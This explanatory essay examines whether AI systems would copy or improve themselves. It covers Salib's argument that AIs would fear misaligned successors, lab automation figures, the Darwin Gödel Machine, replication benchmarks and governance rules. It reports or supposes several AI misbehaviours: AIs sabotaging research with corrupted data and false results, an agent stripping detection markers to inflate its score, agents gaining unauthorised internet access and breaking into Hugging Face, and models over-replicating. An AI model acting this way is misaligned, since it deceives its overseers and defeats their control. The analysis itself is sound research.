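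Rice's theorem implies that no automatic check can accept every improvement and reject everything else. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows how a proposed successor could defeat such a check. It uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program that runs the check on itself, then behaves badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Checks that make random choices also fail, since none can keep its chance of error at or below one third in every case. It is also impossible to build a search procedure that meets the weaker requirement of finding one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any.

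A builder can still get a guarantee by limiting the length of each test and the number of proposals considered, but the guarantee applies only to the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score rises every time while the true quality falls. This could happen, for example, if the tests covered only the first hour of work and each new version did slightly better in that hour but slightly worse afterwards.

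An exact copy doesn't need this kind of test, because an operator can compare the two files bit by bit. If they match, the copy has the same abilities, goals and faults as the original. A copying error is much easier to find than a subtle change in a newly trained system's goals. An AI willing to rely on evidence therefore has grounds to treat the two cases differently, since it can verify a copy directly but can only sample the behaviour of an improved successor.

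### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

The usual argument that an AI would want to improve itself is that greater capability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, replies that the best-known reasons for people to fear advanced AI also apply to an AI that is considering a more advanced successor. He uses words such as "fear" for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it has feelings. He makes three claims:

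1. An AI that could improve itself has reason not to, because a more capable system with different goals could threaten both the AI and what it is trying to achieve.
2. AIs that could improve themselves would probably recognize this danger before they knew how to prevent it.
3. AIs that wanted to avoid improvement could cooperate to resist it, despite pressure from competition.

The AI would have to solve alignment, which here means making the successor pursue the goals that its builder intends. Salib argues that training does not reliably produce the goal that a training objective describes, so an AI could not count on an advantage over people from being able to give its successor the same objective it had itself.

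He cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment, where each chest required a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value collecting keys, which had only correlated with success during training.

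Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips but learned to value bending metal into their shape. It trains a successor with the same training objective, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees this as wasting metal that it could have bent. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

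An AI that rewrote itself instead of building a separate system would face the same problem. It would have to judge the change by its current goals, which further training could alter. Salib's AI might refuse even if it cared nothing about its own survival, unlike Good's fictional machine, which wanted to keep its job.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans had already used formal economic models to examine an AI's incentive to improve itself. According to Salib, these models assume that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in accumulating power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. Salib makes neither assumption, because his argument also covers retraining and changes to an AI's own code, and he treats alignment as something an AI might eventually learn.

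### The order in which three abilities appear

In Salib's account, an AI's actions would depend on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, becomes aware of the risk and becomes able to align a successor. The table lists the six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
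| Improvement, awareness, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, awareness | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Awareness, alignment, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | Low |
| Alignment, awareness, improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, awareness | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

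Fear of a successor causes an AI to pause only if it learns alignment last. If it learns alignment before it can improve itself, it has no reason to hold back once it can, whether it became aware of the risk before or after learning alignment. Salib nevertheless rates the danger as low in one of these cases and high in the other, which is not entirely consistent.

He considers the first order in the table the most likely, because awareness seems easiest and alignment hardest. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that an AI needs some awareness of its goals to improve itself deliberately, and that a search for aligned systems will turn up many capable but unaligned ones along the way. He therefore expects progress to level off at about human level, "at least if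 the AIs have any say".

The difficulty ranking is plausible, but the claim about awareness is weaker. An AI could improve itself by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a test score, as some coding agents already do, without considering what a successor might want. Salib's argument concerns agents that plan around their own goals, so he excludes such systems, but they could still take part in an intelligence explosion. An AI might also explain the risk when asked, as GPT-4 could when Salib tested it, but still ignore it in its work.

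Salib argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. He finds some reassurance in this possibility, but he may be too optimistic. An AI that learned to align successors to itself would pass on its own goals, and people would benefit only if those goals were good for them or if people learned the method in time to use it.

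### Copies with the same goals

Copying seems to avoid the alignment problem, since an exact copy has exactly the same goals. Salib sees two remaining difficulties.

The first problem is that a large group can behave in ways that none of its members intended, as companies and governments sometimes do. A million copies might all want the same result and still waste effort, spread each other's mistakes or settle on a bad plan. This problem depends on the number of copies, so a single backup copy would not cause it.

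Sharing a goal can also make two systems rivals. If an AI wants as much metal bent as possible, regardless of what bends it, a copy helps by bending more. But if the AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the bending too, and they will compete for the same metal. Two people who both want to become prime minister are rivals in the same way.

Salib thinks goals of the second kind are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards an AI only for what it does itself. But as long as an AI is the only one bending metal in its training environment, the goals "metal gets bent" and "I bend metal" lead to the same actions and rewards, so training could teach the AI either one.

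Whether an AI would see a copy or successor as a rival also depends on what it counts as itself. If it counts every running instance of the same weights, its copies are not rivals. If it counts only the current instance, both copies and separate successors are rivals, even a successor that differs only in being better at bending metal. An AI might still accept rival copies for a short job if it could make sure they shut down afterwards.

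### Improvement that leaves the goals alone

Some improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. A faster chip can run the same weights and produce the same answers sooner. An AI can check more efficient software by comparing its outputs with the old version's. It could also give itself better tools, such as a larger database, without retraining.

Salib accepts that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve itself, but he says it might require large projects, such as a chip factory, that people would notice and could stop. He also suggests that a system running much faster might develop different priorities, because a slow outside world would present it with different problems and opportunities.

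That leaves a large gap in the argument, because a speed explosion needs only faster machines, and the labour explosion described earlier needs only software that gets more work out of the same chips. Either could advance far before the AI had to train a successor with uncertain goals. An AI could start on rented servers, without building a factory.

More labour could also shorten the pause that Salib predicts, so an AI that refused to build a successor might not refuse for long. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers made progress about 63 times as fast. If alignment research sped up by the same factor, a problem that would have taken 50 years would take less than ten months. The speedup may be different for alignment, especially if the copies share the same blind spots.

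### When refusing is also risky

An AI that declines to build a successor may still be replaced or overtaken. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals, and thinks a successor of its own design would have a 40% chance. It then has reason to build one even though it has not solved alignment. Rival AIs create the same pressure. Each might prefer that nobody built a stronger system, but build one for fear that another would do so first.

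Salib's third claim is that AIs could be better than people at agreeing to hold back from self-improvement. At first, only a few AIs might be able to improve themselves, which would make agreement easier. They might reveal their plans by showing each other their code, and exact copies could partly predict each other's choices. He adds that if each AI would rather hold back as long as the others do, an agreement might be easier to reach than in a standard arms race.

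These advantages are doubtful. An AI would have to interpret another AI's code to judge its intentions from it, as Salib acknowledges in a footnote. But he also argues that AIs cannot align their successors, partly because they cannot interpret the goals hidden in a model's weights. AIs that could read each other's intentions would have solved much of the problem that was supposed to deter them from building successors. Copies could judge each other's intentions more easily, since they can reason about each other by reasoning about themselves, but they would still be rivals if each valued only its own work.

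### Successors that people order

An intelligence explosion in the broad sense does not require the AI to want anything. A company can ask its models to write training code, run experiments and find errors, and the company can then train the next model. Conitzer's AI trained a small language model because he asked it to. That model was too weak to threaten the AI that trained it, so the example doesn't test Salib's claim, but it shows that the wish for a new system can come entirely from a person.

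An AI might also have no objection to a successor. If its goal is to complete its current task, and that task is to improve a training method, it achieves its goal by helping. Salib's argument works best for a system that cares about what happens long after the task is over.

Salib recognizes that people could push AI past human level on their own, or by letting millions of human-level instances work together. He suggests that reluctant AIs might try to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. If enough AIs did this without being caught, they could slow progress considerably. Developers who noticed could go back to an older model, use narrower tools, do more of the work themselves or train the next model to be more willing. Reluctance would then delay the loop only while developers depended on reluctant systems.

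### Obstacles to copying and to improvement

A system that only runs faster falls between an exact copy and a newly trained successor, so the table treats it separately.

| Obstacle | Exact copy | Same system, only faster | Newly trained successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent demands a proof and uses the same axioms as the new system | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Tests can miss faults | Hardly matters, because the files match | Small, because the outputs should match | Serious |
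| Training can change the goals | Does not arise | Does not arise, though behaviour may change at high speed | Serious |
| The goal refers to its owner | Can make the copy a rival | Small if it replaces the original | Can make the successor a rival |
| Groups behave differently from their members | Matters if there are many copies | Does not arise with one system | Matters if there are many successors |

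The most serious difference between copies and successors may be temporary. Lermen thinks automated researchers might eventually discover AI designs that are easier to interpret. An AI that could find its goals in its own weights could look for the same goals in a successor before switching it on. It would still have to work out whether the successor would interpret those goals the same way in situations neither had encountered.

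## Copying and improvement in present systems, tests and rules

AI companies often copy their models, and the work is mostly routine. Producing a better model takes much of their staff, money and hardware.

### What a copy and a successor cost

A model with ten trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 20-terabyte file, which takes about four and a half hours to send to another data centre at 10 gigabits a second. Most of the cost of a copy comes from the chips it occupies while it runs. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

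Developing a successor model takes a long series of experiments to decide what to train and how, then months of training. Both stages use chips, so a company that fills its data centres with copies of its current model may have to wait longer for the next one.

### How much AI research AI does

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Favaro and Clark suspect is also somewhat too high.

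Writing code is only part of research. In September 2026, Favaro and P. Wright tried to cover the rest in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 described their method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Favaro and Wright sorted about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's work records, internal messages and documents into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI was in charge.

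Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August, up from 1% or less in early 2026. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Leading means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. One weakness of the method is that Claude was judging itself.

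OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour its research staff worked. Before June, they had run for less time than the staff worked. Part of this growth comes from running more instances, since many researchers run four or more agents at once. The ratio measures hours, not results, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

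A company could write eight times as much code without improving its models any faster. METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster over 11 weeks, and its study included interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

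The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is still better evidence about successors than the figures on code, because it concerns how quickly the models improved.

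Many people were sceptical of Anthropic's June figures, and *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their responses. It quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks". Other observers saw a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. METR's later study partly answers the first objection, since it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the second objection still holds.

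### What people still do

At both companies, people choose the direction. OpenAI's staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

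In an experiment at Anthropic, AI agents outperformed human researchers on a problem that people had chosen. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

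Favaro and Clark also tested research judgement. They found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, to be better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. In another 127 cases, in which the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions to be better only about 20% of the time.

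People also review what the agents produce, and Anthropic reports that they have become a bottleneck because its engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. People are also a bottleneck in oversight. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system at Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

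### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, combines copying and improvement on a small scale. It starts with one simple coding agent, whose program gives a language model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

Each round adds new agents to an archive of earlier ones:

1. The system selects parents from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
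2. A language model reads the records of a parent's attempts at test tasks and proposes a change.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could, for example, view and edit files more precisely, and make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. They also beat the original agent when the researchers substituted other language models, so the benefits were not limited to the model that had produced the changes.

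The archive mattered because some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest agent and built on it, the agents improved much less. The researchers also tried having the first agent make every change, instead of letting improved agents make them. This did worse than the full system, which is some evidence that the agents were getting better at improving agents.

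The benchmarks, the language model and the procedure for selecting parents all stayed fixed, but the agents could still exploit a weakness in a test. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get agents to stop falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such reports.

The system therefore both copies and improves, but it copies only the program around a language model that all the agents share.

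Zhang and colleagues, a different group, use a three-level scale. A system can change its code without getting better, get better at its tasks within a fixed framework, or get better at improving. They think no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level, and note that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on outside benchmarks. The comparison with the unchanging first agent suggests that the machine took a small step towards the third level, within the limits of what one fixed language model can do.

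### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 86 self-replication tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on other hardware, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had the most trouble with passing identity checks and setting up lasting deployments. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

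The institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. A model's success rate on the whole process could be lower. If it had a 60% chance at each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process under easier conditions. In December 2024, they reported that two models with publicly available weights had made working copies of themselves, one in half of its trials and the other in nine-tenths. The researchers gave the models suitable software tools and access to their own weights, so the models didn't face most of the obstacles that RepliBench covers.

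As with quines, whether an AI can copy itself depends on what its surroundings provide. An AI that can start a second instance on its operator's servers may be unable to do so anywhere else. A replication test therefore measures the AI together with the permissions, tools and defences present in the test.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a 2025 study, tested whether AI models would make copies that nobody asked for. It put 21 models in charge of realistic jobs, such as balancing the load on a group of servers, where a model could start more instances than it needed. More than half showed a marked tendency to replicate too much under pressure. Unlike RepliBench, the study measures what models tend to do when they already have the means to replicate.

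In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents used some of the same skills outside a replication test. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another set up a shared message board and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Chan and colleagues do not report that any agent copied its own weights elsewhere, but they warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their owners' computers.

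### Whether the two kinds of score move together

Tests of AI research ability have shown rapid progress too. In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, in which AI agents and human experts work on the same seven research engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Favaro and Clark caution that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

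Scores on replication and research tests have risen over the same few years, but this is weak evidence that one ability leads to the other. Both tasks require an AI to write code, use a computer and recover from mistakes over many steps. Models have improved at all of these, which could explain both trends. A stronger test would compare models of similar general ability to see whether those that do better at research also do better at replication.

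The failures are more informative, because AI systems fail at self-copying and at AI research for different reasons. In RepliBench, models had trouble proving an identity to a cloud company, which has nothing to do with AI research. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI falls short in choosing problems and judging results, but copying a file requires little of either skill. The two models in the Fudan experiment could copy themselves under easy conditions but were far from being able to run a research project.

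Larger models are often better at the research needed for self-improvement, but self-copying can be harder for them because they need more hardware. The Fudan models had about 70 billion weights each, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A model with ten trillion weights needs more than 140 times as much memory. If it escaped from its developer's servers, it would have to find a large cluster of advanced chips to run at full size, while the smaller models would need only a few.

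Replication tests also have a maximum score, which an AI reaches once it can reliably make a working copy of itself. Research ability has no such limit, so a model with the top score on every replication test could still have much room to improve as a researcher.

Neither kind of test settles how close an intelligence explosion is. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems that do well on benchmarks may not speed up real work. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

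### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. The first is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both making exact copies and creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

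Because this wording includes new systems of similar ability, changing one weight and calling the result a different model does not get around it. It also applies to an AI that builds a separate successor without changing its own code. But it exempts whatever people approve and help with, which at present includes nearly all AI research by AI. An intelligence explosion in which managers approved every successor would not cross the line.

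It is also hard to say when an AI has crossed the line. The Fudan researchers concluded that the two models they tested had crossed it, because the models could copy themselves without further human help. One could reply that people had asked for the copies and supplied the tools. Individual scientists issued the statement, so no authority decides such cases or enforces the result.

### The companies' own rules

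The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe dangers, grouped the two abilities in a category called "model autonomy" in December 2023. The category covered surviving and replicating outside the company's control as well as conducting AI research. The April 2025 version separated them. AI self-improvement became one of three tracked categories, which have thresholds that trigger safeguards. Autonomous replication became a research category, which OpenAI studies but did not give such thresholds.

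The higher of the two thresholds for self-improvement, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. One sign would be an AI that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be several consecutive months in which new generations of models arrive in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The second sign measures generation time almost directly, so it would detect rapid successor building however OpenAI achieved it. It would miss an AI that copied itself to outside servers and did no research there.

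Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a warning sign. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a checkpoint for general autonomy, which would prompt more testing, and introduced separate thresholds for AI research. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold:

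1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in a November filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's central estimate matches the required doubling, but the range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below it. The study also mainly measured well-defined tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had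 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Unlike a rule about copying or successors, a threshold for the pace of progress applies whether the acceleration comes from a million copies of an ordinary researcher or from one excellent successor. But unless the company predicts the acceleration correctly, it can confirm it only after the acceleration has begun.

### Laws

The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". This passage guides the interpretation of the law but does not ban either activity. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps them comply and lists self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities they should consider.

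California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, does not mention self-copying or self-improvement. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. One such risk is that a model evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage. A model that copied itself to outside servers might be covered if the harm were foreseeable and large enough. A successor model that the company had asked for would be covered only if its development or use created a risk of that kind.

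Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose which statistics to publish in 2026, and Tadepalli says it is unclear whether these are the most useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports with data on the pace of progress and the share of research that AI does.

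The table shows what each rule would catch.

| Rule | An AI copies itself without permission | A company runs more copies | AI helps people build a successor | An AI builds a successor without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the successor is at least as capable |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Studied, but no threshold | Only if research speeds up enough | Yes, above a set level of ability or pace | Yes, above the same level |
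| Anthropic's acceleration threshold, July 2026 | No | Only if progress doubles | Only if progress doubles | Only if progress doubles |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A risk to assess | No | A risk to assess | A risk to assess |
| California's act | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | No | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | Only as part of a catastrophic risk |

None of these rules directly limits how many copies a company may run. A rule can also stop an AI from copying itself without stopping it from building a successor. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to be done on isolated networks, partly to keep model weights from getting out. An AI on such a network could still help design and train its successor.

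Restricting a single model may also do little to slow research overall. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure computers because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.
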